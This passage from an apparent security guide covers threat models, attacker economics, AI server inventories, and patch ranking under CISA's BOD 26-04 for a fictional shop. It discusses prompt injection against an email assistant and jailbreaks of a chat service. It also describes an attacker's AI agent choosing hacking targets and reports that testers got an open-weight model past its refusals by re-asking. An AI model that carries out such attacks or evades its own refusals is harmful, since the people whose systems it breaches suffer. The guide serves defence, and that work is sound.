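| Goal | Customers' names, addresses and orders | Computing power and stored passwords | An answer that the supplier trained the model to refuse |
| Knowledge | How prompt injection works, and a good guess at the assistant's tools | The public advisory, a published exploit and the source code | The published jailbreak |
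| Access | Can email the company and read the replies | Can connect to the server, without a login | Can type in the chat box |
| Budget | A few days and many throwaway addresses | A script that spends seconds on each server | A free evening |
| Tolerance of being caught | High, if nobody can trace the addresses | High, since a blocked attacker moves on to the next server | High, and some visitors want to post the result |
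| Gain | Material for delivery scams, worth perhaps a few pounds per customer | Cryptocurrency, or passwords to sell | Amusement, attention or the forbidden material |

The attacker's goal should be defined as something the attacker can use. A fraudster can make money from a list of people who are expecting a parcel, but not merely from getting a model to follow an injected instruction. Defining the goal this way also helps defenders notice other routes to it. If the fraudster can get the same addresses by phoning Pellwick's help desk and pretending to be a courier, an expensive filter on the email assistant will change very little.

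One system may need several threat models. A former employee who wants a particular customer's address would know how the order lookup works and need only one success, but would be afraid of being identified. Someone who takes over servers in bulk has probably never heard of Pellwick. Defences that discourage one may have no effect on the other.

### Assume that the attacker knows the design

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned exactly how it worked. Only the key, a short secret that its users could easily change, had to stay hidden. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to systems of all kinds. Designs leak because employees leave and anyone can buy a product and take it apart. Replacing a design also takes far longer than replacing a password.

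The principle is a precaution for a system without known flaws, but it describes the actual situation once someone publishes a weakness. An advisory names the product and the affected versions, and a working exploit often follows. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker who maintained a program that collects reports of remote code execution flaws from 17 sources. The program uses a language model to select the exploitable ones and sends alerts. An attacker with such a program may well learn of a flaw in Pellwick's server before Pellwick does.

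Pellwick should also assume that the fraudster knows the email assistant's system prompt, its tools and any filter the company has bought. A filter that relies on keeping its blocked phrases secret will stop working once the fraudster learns them, but restricting the lookup tool to the sender's own orders still works against a fraudster who has read the code.

Some information does have to stay secret, and the operator should know what it is. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes a second Langflow flaw, which lets a logged-in user run another user's workflow by supplying its identifier. The identifier is in effect a key, and its 122 random bits allow about 5 × 10³⁶ possibilities, too many to guess. However, another part of Langflow listed the identifiers, and Clark's team at the security firm Sysdig observed an attacker collecting them there.

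### The unlimited attacker and the work-averse one

A cautious defender assumes that an attacker will make unlimited effort, since we cannot infer from a system's design how hard they will try. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, trace this view to Dolev and Yao's work on cryptography, which requires a system to withstand arbitrary behaviour by a saboteur. Applied to software, this view implies that someone will eventually use any weakness that exists. The AI equivalent is the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Researchers have good reason to test against such attackers, because a defence that stops every attack on a fixed list can still fail against a slightly different one.

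The worst-case view has the advantage that defenders don't have to predict what criminals will do. But it treats every weakness as certain to be used, so it doesn't help them decide which to fix first. It can also waste effort. If Pellwick spends a month preparing for an attack nobody has ever carried out, its Langflow server remains open during that month to anyone with a published exploit.

Allodi and his co-authors start from the attacker's costs instead. They are concerned with mass attackers, who go after large numbers of machines and do not care whose they are. Building a reliable exploit is expensive, while reusing one costs almost nothing, so a mass attacker has reason to stay with an old exploit until too few machines are still open to it. In their model, the number of machines open to the attacker's current exploits at time t is

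N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of possible targets, θ is the fraction with the relevant flaws, and λ is the rate at which owners patch. A new exploit costs C to build and would raise the reachable fraction from θ to θ′. The attacker postpones building it when

C / (r × N) > δ / (λ + δ) × (θ′ − θ)

where r is the revenue from each machine and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The left side compares the cost of the exploit with what all the targets together could yield. The right side depends on how many machines the exploit would add. If a second flaw affects the same version of the same program as the first, it adds no machines, the right side is zero, and any real cost is a reason to wait. If C is close to zero, however, there is no reason to wait, and the authors note that the all-powerful attacker is this special case of their model.

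They tested the model on records that Symantec's security products had collected from more than a million computers, some over as long as three years. Attackers mostly repeated the same exploit and rarely used two flaws in the same version of a program. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The second exploit was largely a copy of the first with the variables renamed, so it took almost no work to build. After about 800 days, a repeat attack became more likely to use a different flaw than to reuse the old one.

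Allodi and colleagues extracted these data in 2013, and their regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. They also concede that a scarcity of good exploit writers could produce much the same pattern. Server software, the category that includes Langflow, fitted the prediction less clearly than browser plugins did. The model also does not cover attackers who choose one valuable victim and prepare an attack for it. The tendency to reuse low-effort attacks seems well supported, but the long delays are a poor guide to 2026. Clark reports that attackers exploited the Langflow flaw on Pellwick's server, CVE-2026-33017, within about 20 hours of its disclosure.

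Apruzzese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for attacks on machine learning. Much of the research in that field uses gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would shift a model's output, to find the changes that fool the model most efficiently. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that showed signs of gradient use. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

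Research usually measures an attacker's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the hours people put in. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 relevant papers from leading security conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money.

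They do not claim to have proved that real attackers never compute gradients, and a successful attack of this kind might never reach an incident database. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but cites the earlier work and adds no new cases. The evidence also predates the wide use of language models, which anyone can attack in plain English. That makes low-effort attacks even easier, so it probably strengthens the economic view.

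### One attacker and two Langflow flaws

Clark's team observed an attacker who used an easy flaw more than a harder one. In June 2026, a single operator attacked one Langflow installation with both CVE-2026-33017, which gives strangers control of the server, and CVE-2026-55255, which needs another user's workflow identifier. The operator tried the first flaw on 22 June and returned on 25 June for about four more rounds with it, but sent only two requests for the second, although the second has the higher severity score (9.9 against 9.3).

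On a server that one company runs for itself, the second flaw gives an attacker nothing beyond what the first does and takes more work to exploit. It is more dangerous on a hosted service with many customers, where the provider may confine each customer's code but the flaw still gives an attacker access to other customers' workflows. Clark concludes from the operator's habits that the motive was money. The attack came from the same address meant to supply the malicious software, which saves money but makes the attack easier to trace and block. The script also retried a failed download about five times, apparently with nobody watching.

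This case involves one operator on one machine, but it fits the wider record, since Clark knew of thousands of earlier attacks on the first flaw and none on the second. It also shows a limit of the economic view. Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking the one popular exploit may sometimes be better than updating the software, but here the attacker had a second exploit ready because trying it took only two requests.

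Pellwick should therefore upgrade past Langflow 1.9.0, which fixes only the first flaw. Clark reports that version 1.9.1 fixes the second, while Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* gives 1.9.2. The Hacker News (2026) reports another flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which lets strangers run code on default installations and which CISA added in August to its list of exploited flaws. Version 1.10.1 fixes it.

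### Which view should decide what

Defenders should use the worst-case view to decide what a system can do at all: which records the email assistant can open, which actions it can take without approval, and which passwords are on the same server as Langflow. These choices are hard to reverse and have to hold against attackers who have not appeared yet. Defenders should also use the worst-case view in testing, because a defence that has only faced attackers who don't know about it has not been tested well.

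Pellwick should use the economic view to decide what to work on first and how to divide its money. The Langflow upgrade comes first because the attack is public, needs no login and earns the attacker money. Preventing the jailbreak of the chat service comes last because the service has no access to customer data and the visitor can get similar material elsewhere. If Pellwick later connects the chat service to its order database, the goal and gain entries will change, and so will the ranking.

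Apruzzese and colleagues point out that defences which work only against attackers with limited knowledge still have value, because such attackers are more common. Someone who planned only for the worst case would reject these defences. Pellwick can reasonably buy a filter that stops copied attacks, as long as nobody uses it to justify giving the email assistant wider permissions.

Using the economic view to set permissions is the more dangerous mistake. "Nobody would go to that much trouble for a tent shop" may be true when someone writes it, but it can become false if the attack gets easier.

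### How many attempts an attacker needs

Suppose that an attack works with probability p on each attempt, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p of working and p is 1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. If p is 0.1%, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. When p is small, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, so a defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work forces the attacker to make about ten times as many.

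Whether that stops anyone depends on the price of an attempt. If an attempt costs c and success is worth G, continuing makes sense while p × G > c. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average and so costs c/p. Say that a successful attack on Pellwick's email assistant is worth £500 and p is 0.1%. A fraudster who sends automated emails at a tenth of a penny each will spend £1 on average before one works. Another who writes each email by hand, at £2 of effort a time, will spend £2,000 and would do better to give up. (These figures are invented.)

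A low success rate also deters attackers who can't risk getting caught. The former employee from the threat model might risk one email but not 3,000, since every failure gives Pellwick another chance to notice. The fraudster can avoid this by sending one email to each of 3,000 shops with similar assistants. Each shop will see only one odd message, and a success rate of p = 0.1% will seem safe to it, but about three of the emails will work, which can be enough to make the fraud profitable.

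The formula can be badly wrong if attempts are not independent. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time on average across many companies might have a 1% chance at every company, or it might work 10% of the time at one company in ten and never at the rest. In the second case, 300 attempts against a company picked at random have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 95%, and further attempts barely help. If s is the share of companies that are vulnerable to the attack and q is the chance per attempt at those companies, the formula becomes s × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ), which can never exceed s. Sysdig's operator ran into something similar when every retry of the download failed for the same reason.

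Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. If the attacker learns from each refusal and rewrites the next attempt, p will rise over time, and a calculation based on the first attempt's success rate will underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Detection helps the defender if it cuts the series short. An operator who reads that a product has "a 1% attack success rate" should therefore ask whether this means 1% of attempts or 1% of attack goals, how many attempts the testers made at each goal, and whether they could adjust the attack as they went.

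### What AI does to the attacker's costs

Until recently, most attacks needed skilled people at several stages, and there were fewer of them than vulnerable companies. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many firms have relied on this shortage without saying so. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Such firms were often right that nobody would bother to attack them. If AI can do the skilled work, attacks that were once unprofitable become worth attempting.

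By May 2026, the attacker whom Unit 42 studied had connected DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to an open-source framework that let it run programs, and he gave it instructions through the messaging service Telegram. Unit 42 could follow his work in detail because the agent, while carrying out one of these instructions, exposed his whole working directory to the internet.

In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent began with CVE-2026-33017. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 Langflow servers and identified one as vulnerable, but could not get in because the exploit needs either automatic login or a publicly shared workflow, and the server had neither. The agent judged Langflow a poor target, compared ten families of products by how many servers ran them, and chose n8n, another workflow builder, partly because its exploit was popular on GitHub. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n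 servers it had found in China and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the agent found no form it could use without logging in, even after scanning more than 50 further servers.

The whole campaign had more than 460 targets, and all the confirmed damage came from the part the attacker did by hand. He stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a network appliance, and ran commands on 11 servers that had Marimo, a data analysis tool, installed. There may be more victims, because he deleted one list of targets. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, but does not show how it arrived at that figure. The logs do, however, show the agent choosing and discarding targets without help.

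In this case, AI made it easy to find victims but did not get anyone into their systems. A thousand more attempts on the same Langflow server would have failed too, because its settings would have been the same each time, while the first attempt might have worked on a server with looser settings. Unit 42 has since reported on attackers who used another open-source framework, Cairn, to break into semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations autonomously, so the failures in May don't show that agents are incapable of break-ins.

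Controlled tests give a better idea of how quickly the effort an attack requires is changing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with the two newest models already ahead of that trend. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate were 30% and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried nine times would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. However, ten attempts are a small sample, and the simulated network had no defenders who could notice failed attempts.

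By December, AISI had built a much harder simulated network, with stronger protections and no planted way in. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about 15 hours.

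That does not mean that anyone with $168 can break into any company, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that customers of these models face, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models skip part of the intended route. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and Pellwick has no security team.

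Safeguards make attacks harder for now. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests from the attacker Unit 42 described, and the company closed an account that it linked to him. Attackers can avoid such controls by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. When one of the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, the testers could usually get it to comply by asking again.

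The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far. An attacker could buy about seventy DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though they would be of little use if they all got stuck at the same step.

In the work-averse model, all this lowers C, the cost of a new exploit. As C falls, attackers have less reason to use only one exploit per program or to wait years before building another, so they behave more as the worst-case view assumes. Other tasks, such as turning stolen data into money or avoiding arrest, may not get easier as quickly, so attackers will probably still prefer easy targets, but more targets will be easy. Pellwick should date the budget entries in its threat model and review them every few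 months, because an attack that took a skilled person a week in spring may need only a rented model by autumn.

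## Listing the weaknesses you have and ranking them

Pellwick's managers wrote threat models for the three systems they could name, but someone scanning the internet might find a fourth. An operator therefore has to list what it runs and match that list against known weaknesses before deciding what to fix first.

### The inventory

Each system gets a row, with enough detail for someone to check it against a new advisory in a few minutes. For an AI system, the row should record:

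- the model, its exact version and who hosts it, with a date, since a supplier may change the model behind a name
- the software that serves the model and any agent framework, such as Ollama or Langflow, with version numbers
- the connectors, meaning every mailbox, database, MCP server or other tool that the model can use, and what each one permits
- the credentials stored on the system, and what each of them opens
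- every address at which someone outside the company can reach it
- the person responsible for it

Memory is a poor source for most of this list, but engineers can identify connectors by querying the software itself. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), an MCP server can return a structured list of its tools, with descriptions and parameters, and the standard does not require a login to get it. Attackers can use the same tool list, and Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026.

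Credentials need the most care on gateways, which hold keys to many other services. Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that researchers at TrendAI, part of Trend Micro, found more than 23,000 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet, over 3,000 of them with MCP enabled. In some deployments, the tools ran under the same cloud identity as the gateway, so anyone who took over the gateway could use whatever the tools could. An operator can see this overlap only if someone has written down what each credential gives access to.

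The addresses should come from a scan made outside the company's own network, because settings record only what an engineer intended. For example, a normal installation of Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine. But *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard instructions for Ollama's official Docker image, a packaged copy that many people use on servers, make it listen on every network connection the machine has. In the bulletin announcing its new patching rules, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to tag every publicly exposed asset and confirm their exposed addresses each quarter. Pellwick has few enough addresses to check them every week.

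Systems that staff installed without approval are the hardest to list. Akamai, which sells security products, claims that nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security. That figure covers staff use of AI in general, not forgotten servers, but it suggests that an inventory based on purchase records will have gaps. Expense claims for model subscriptions, cloud bills for GPUs, and logs of connections to model suppliers can fill some of those gaps. Asking staff also helps, as does promising that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

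### How many AI servers are exposed

Such gaps seem to be common. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys found AI-related software at 267,915 internet addresses in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025. The count covers 44 products, and n8n accounts for 113,926 of the hosts. Of the n8n servers that report a version, 76.1% run one with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher for severity. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the number of Langflow instances grew 169% in nine months.

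A server running an affected version is not always exploitable. The agent that Unit 42 followed found three n8n servers with vulnerable versions and could not break into any of them. Figures for servers running affected versions are therefore better evidence of how many owners leave old software where strangers can reach it than of how many servers an attacker could break into.

Xu and colleagues scanned all IPv4 internet addresses for Ollama, on its usual port, almost every day for a year. On the last day, in February 2026, they found 16,059 exposed servers. Over the year they found 152,137 different addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on only one day and 10.3% on at least 90 days. A reported count can therefore vary almost tenfold depending on whether it covers a day or a year. The median address was visible on five days, so an operator that scans its own network once a quarter would probably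 miss most servers like these.

The researchers also followed addresses that ran versions affected by five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of them later reported a fixed version, while 30% to 65% disappeared. The share of outdated servers fell for most of the flaws, but mainly because new servers ran newer software. Some owners may have upgraded and changed address at the same time, which would look like a disappearance, so the true rate of patching is probably higher. Many addresses still reported an affected version when the tracking ended.

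*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scan on 10 November 2026 in which the security firm Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%). The signs were in the servers' model lists, which include models that strangers load or create. Anyone who discovers a forgotten Ollama server should read that list before switching the server off.

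### Matching the list against known weaknesses

The next step is to compare each row with the suppliers' advisories, the KEV catalog and a database of CVEs. Girnus and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025, about 41 a week, so software should do most of the comparing. Many scanning tools work from a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components inside a program. Scanning this list also finds software that nobody chose deliberately. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that when attackers began using two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, CISA warned that PHP is often a component of other software and may not be directly observable.

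Matching by version number misses weaknesses whose records name no fixed version. Xu and colleagues had to leave two Ollama CVEs out of their analysis for this reason, and the record for Ray's missing login named no fixed version for two years. Searching by product name as well will find these. A fix can also be incomplete. TrendAI lists a case where somebody bypassed the official fix for an AI gateway, so a patched product still needs checking against new advisories.

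The search finds at least three flaws in Pellwick's version of Langflow, and upgrading to version 1.10.1 should fix all of them. Grouping flaws by the action that fixes them saves time, because three urgent entries for one server otherwise look like three separate jobs.

Model weaknesses have no equivalent of the KEV catalog, so the operator has to read the supplier's own test results and search published research by type of system as well as by model name. A paper about hidden instructions in email is relevant to Pellwick's assistant even if the researchers tested a different model, because all current models read data the same way they read instructions.

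### A register for model weaknesses

Model weaknesses need their own register, where entries stay open for as long as the system runs. The email assistant's vulnerability to prompt injection, for example, has no CVE and doesn't suit a patch list, where entries close when someone installs a new version. It would either stay overdue until everybody learned to ignore it or be wrongly marked as fixed after the supplier next retrained the model.

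An entry names the class of weakness, the system, and what an attacker could reach through the system's permissions. Its owner should be a named person with the authority to switch the system off or pay for changes, rather than an engineer who can only ask someone else to act. The entry should also include the date and result of the last test, because results go out of date whenever the supplier changes the model or the operator changes its tools.

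If the operator accepts part of the risk, someone should write down why, sign it and set a review date. "Low likelihood" is not enough of a reason because nobody can check it later. Pellwick might write: "The assistant may be tricked into sending a customer a rude or false reply. We accept this because the assistant can open only the sender's own order and cannot issue refunds. Review on 1 March, or when anyone changes the model or its tools." A new employee could check whether those limits were still in place.

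### What CVSS and EPSS measure

Operators with long patch lists usually sort them by a published score. The most familiar is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score, the number in most advisories, combines how hard the flaw is to exploit (for example, whether the attacker needs a login or a user's help) with how much confidentiality, integrity or availability the victim would lose. The base score is the same for everyone who runs the product and doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether a particular copy is reachable from the internet.

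Sorting by severity also leaves many flaws at the top, since Girnus and colleagues report that nearly half of the AI-related flaws with a score are rated high or critical. The order within that group can mislead too. Of the two Langflow flaws, the attacker Sysdig observed mostly used the one with the lower score. Both PHP flaws scored 9.2, but MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that two days after the patch, the security firm CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts. A working attack had to be adapted to each target's version and application.

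The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. A statistical model updates the estimate daily, using facts about the flaw and records of past attacks. EPSS is good for sorting a backlog of thousands of flaws, most of which nobody will ever attack.

The estimate is the chance of an attack anywhere the system's data sources cover, not of an attack on Pellwick in particular. A flaw in an AI product that few sensors monitor can score low even while attackers are exploiting it. The probabilities also accumulate. Suppose an operator ignores 40 flaws because each has an EPSS of only 2%. If they are independent, the chance that attackers will use at least one of them somewhere in the next month is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. EPSS also relies on CVE identifiers, so it has no estimate for most model weaknesses.

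### CISA's Directive 26-04

In June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders US federal civilian agencies to patch by real-world risk instead of treating severity as the main guide (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Agencies must meet its deadlines from 7 December 2026. Pellwick does not have to, but CISA recommends the approach to other organisations, and it is simple enough for a small company to use.

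CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline for each flaw on four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Does exploiting it give the attacker partial or total control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, written to help agencies follow the directive, defines the terms more precisely. A system is exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network, wherever it physically is. An attack that discloses all the information on the system counts as total control. The guide also reproduces CISA's sixteen-row decision table. Putting the KEV question in the columns shortens the table to eight rows without changing any deadline.

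| Exposed? | Automatable? | Control | In the KEV catalog | Not in the KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
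| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next upgrade |

Forensic triage means checking whether someone has already broken into the system. Agencies must do it when the flaw is in the KEV catalog, the flaw gives total control, and either the system is exposed or the attack can be automated. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

CISA writes that, for every CVE, it publishes answers to every question except exposure. Verma and Hindman (2026) write in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* that CISA's main service for this covers under half of all CVEs. They work for Securin, which benefits if operators need more help, but anyone who finds no answer for a flaw will have to decide without one. For such cases, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, sensibly requires its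 suppliers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the suppliers have evidence otherwise. Operators always have to answer the exposure question themselves, and their answers can only be as accurate as their inventories.

These are maximum times, and IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that they are calendar days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. He also expects such deadlines to be frequent, but CISA's analysis of one large agency put only 1% of flaws in the three-day group and found that 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An operator whose AI servers face the internet will probably have a larger share of urgent flaws than an agency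 with thousands of office computers.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* adds that a deadline can move when circumstances change, such as when an operator takes a system off the internet. If a flaw is not in the KEV catalog, but attackers can automate its use and gain total control, disconnecting the system extends the deadline from 3 days to 60. If the flaw is listed, the deadline stays at 3 days with triage. That seems right, since an attacker may have got in before the system was disconnected.

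### Ranking Pellwick's three weaknesses

CISA wrote the four questions for software flaws. Nobody has tested this reference's version for model weaknesses, which changes the questions as follows.

A model is exposed if an untrusted person can get text to it by any route. Pellwick's email assistant would be exposed even on a machine with no public address, because anyone can send an email. Instead of using the KEV catalog, the operator looks for reports of real attacks on comparable systems and for attacks recorded in its own logs. It assumes that attackers can automate the attack unless it has evidence otherwise. How much control an attacker gains depends on what the model's tools permit.

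The deadline also needs a new meaning, since the operator cannot install a fix. By the deadline, the operator must either reduce what a successful attack can do or sign a written acceptance of the risk.

| | Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017 | Prompt injection in the email assistant | Published jailbreak of the chat service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed? | Yes, the server is on the internet | Yes, anyone can email it | Yes, anyone can type in the box |
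| Used in real attacks? | Yes, in the KEV catalog | None that Pellwick knows of | None that Pellwick knows of |
| Automatable? | Yes | Assumed | Assumed |
| Control | Total | Total, if the lookup tool opens any order | Partial, since it produces only text |
| Deadline | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 14 days |

Langflow still comes first, and disconnecting the server takes minutes. CISA listed the flaw in March, so Pellwick is months late and should check for a break-in even though it isn't a federal agency. Restricting the lookup tool to the sender's own orders comes next. Once that restriction is in place, prompt injection gives an attacker only partial control, and the remaining risk moves to the 14-day group, where Pellwick can test the assistant and complete the register entry. The chat service comes last.

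Under CERT/CC's definitions, an exploit also counts as partial if it offers only a very small chance of total control. An attacker who can automate attempts will make many, so the relevant chance is that of succeeding at least once over a whole campaign. An operator who considers only a single attempt might wrongly downgrade a prompt injection that works once in a thousand attempts.

The table is also coarse, because CISA's questions measure control over the software and leave out what the software protects. If Pellwick learned that someone had used the jailbreak on another shop, the chat service's deadline would drop to three days, the same as the assistant's, although the damage would still be an embarrassing answer about tents. Among weaknesses with the same deadline, the "gain" entries in the threat models are a better guide to which one to fix first.

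### How a ranking goes wrong

The KEV catalog often lists a flaw after attackers have begun using it. The Tom's Hardware article *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that researchers at the network company Lumen had tracked since April 2026. Most of the victims seemed to run old versions of AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama. The attackers most likely got into LiteLLM through CVE-2026-42271, which had been fixed in April. They started scanning widely in May, and CISA added the flaw to the catalog in June. Operators who waited for the listing would have started patching too late. Those who used all four questions would probably have set a three-day deadline in April, because that deadline applies to an exposed system with an automatable flaw that gives total control, even if the flaw isn't listed.

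The PHP flaws followed the same order, but faster. Attackers tried to exploit them hours before the public announcement, and the flaws were added to KEV five days after the patch. No ranking helps against attacks that come before the warning. How to use the first hours after an advisory is a separate problem.

Scoring each flaw alone can also hide how attackers combine them. In October 2026, CISA listed two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to company networks. According to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026), attackers had used both with a third flaw in one operation. CISA set a deadline of three days with triage for one and two weeks for the other. When an advisory reports that attackers use several flaws together, giving all of them the shortest deadline is safer.

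A ranking also leaves out whatever is missing from the inventory, and new products can spread quickly. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, first came with a control panel in the version released on 5 January 2026. Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. A company that finished a careful inventory at New Year could have had several exposed panels missing from it by early April. Old systems may be in the inventory but listed under an owner who left years ago. If nobody claims a server, the operator can disconnect it from the network and keep it intact for a few weeks in case somebody complains.

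Accepted risks can become more serious over time. Suppose that Pellwick accepts the jailbreak of its chat service, and someone later connects the service to the order database so that visitors can track their parcels. The jailbreak may now help a stranger obtain other people's addresses, but the signed acceptance makes it look as if somebody has already considered this. Whoever approves a new connector should therefore have to read the system's entries in the register first. An acceptance should also lapse on its review date unless somebody signs it again, and the weakness should then go back on the list with its original deadline.

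## Patching and stopgaps in the hours after an advisory

Under its ranking, Pellwick has three days to deal with its Langflow server. When the server's flaw became public in March 2026, attackers began using it in less than a day, but the finished release that fixed it took nearly four weeks to appear. Until then, operators had to protect themselves by other means, and some probably thought they had already patched.

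### The first day of CVE-2026-33017

Langflow lets users publish a workflow that visitors can run without an account. The server should run only the stored workflow, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017*, it also accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor and ran any code in it without sandboxing.

The advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attempt to use the flaw at 16:04 the next day, just under twenty hours later. In Britain, this was Tuesday evening to Wednesday afternoon, so a company like Pellwick had most of one working day to react. Less than five hours after the first attempt, an attacker was copying the passwords and keys stored on a server.

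These servers were decoys that Sysdig put online a few hours after the advisory, so an earlier attack elsewhere could have gone unseen. There were probably few attackers. Attacks on the decoys came from six internet addresses in the first two days, but four sent identical instructions and the other two sent stolen data to the same place. Sysdig thinks each group was likely a single operator.

Sysdig also wrote that no public exploit code existed at the time, and news reports repeated it. That may be true of separate exploit code on GitHub, but OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a database of open-source flaws, contains a complete working demonstration, and that copy was only eleven minutes newer than the advisory. The twenty hours therefore show how long attackers took to notice and use a set of instructions, and are little evidence of how fast they can build an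 exploit from a vague description. Operators can check whether an advisory includes a demonstration, in which case attacks can start as soon as somebody reads it.

The official lists were slower than Langflow's advisory. NVD received its record of the flaw on 20 March, two days after the first attempt to exploit it. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to address it. An engineer who subscribed to Langflow's advisories could have learned of the flaw on the first evening, rather than from the KEV listing a week after the attacks began.

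### Which version fixed it

The Langflow flaw affected every version before 1.9.0, but press accounts differ on the range. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* gives 1.8.1 and earlier, while Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives 1.8.2 and earlier.

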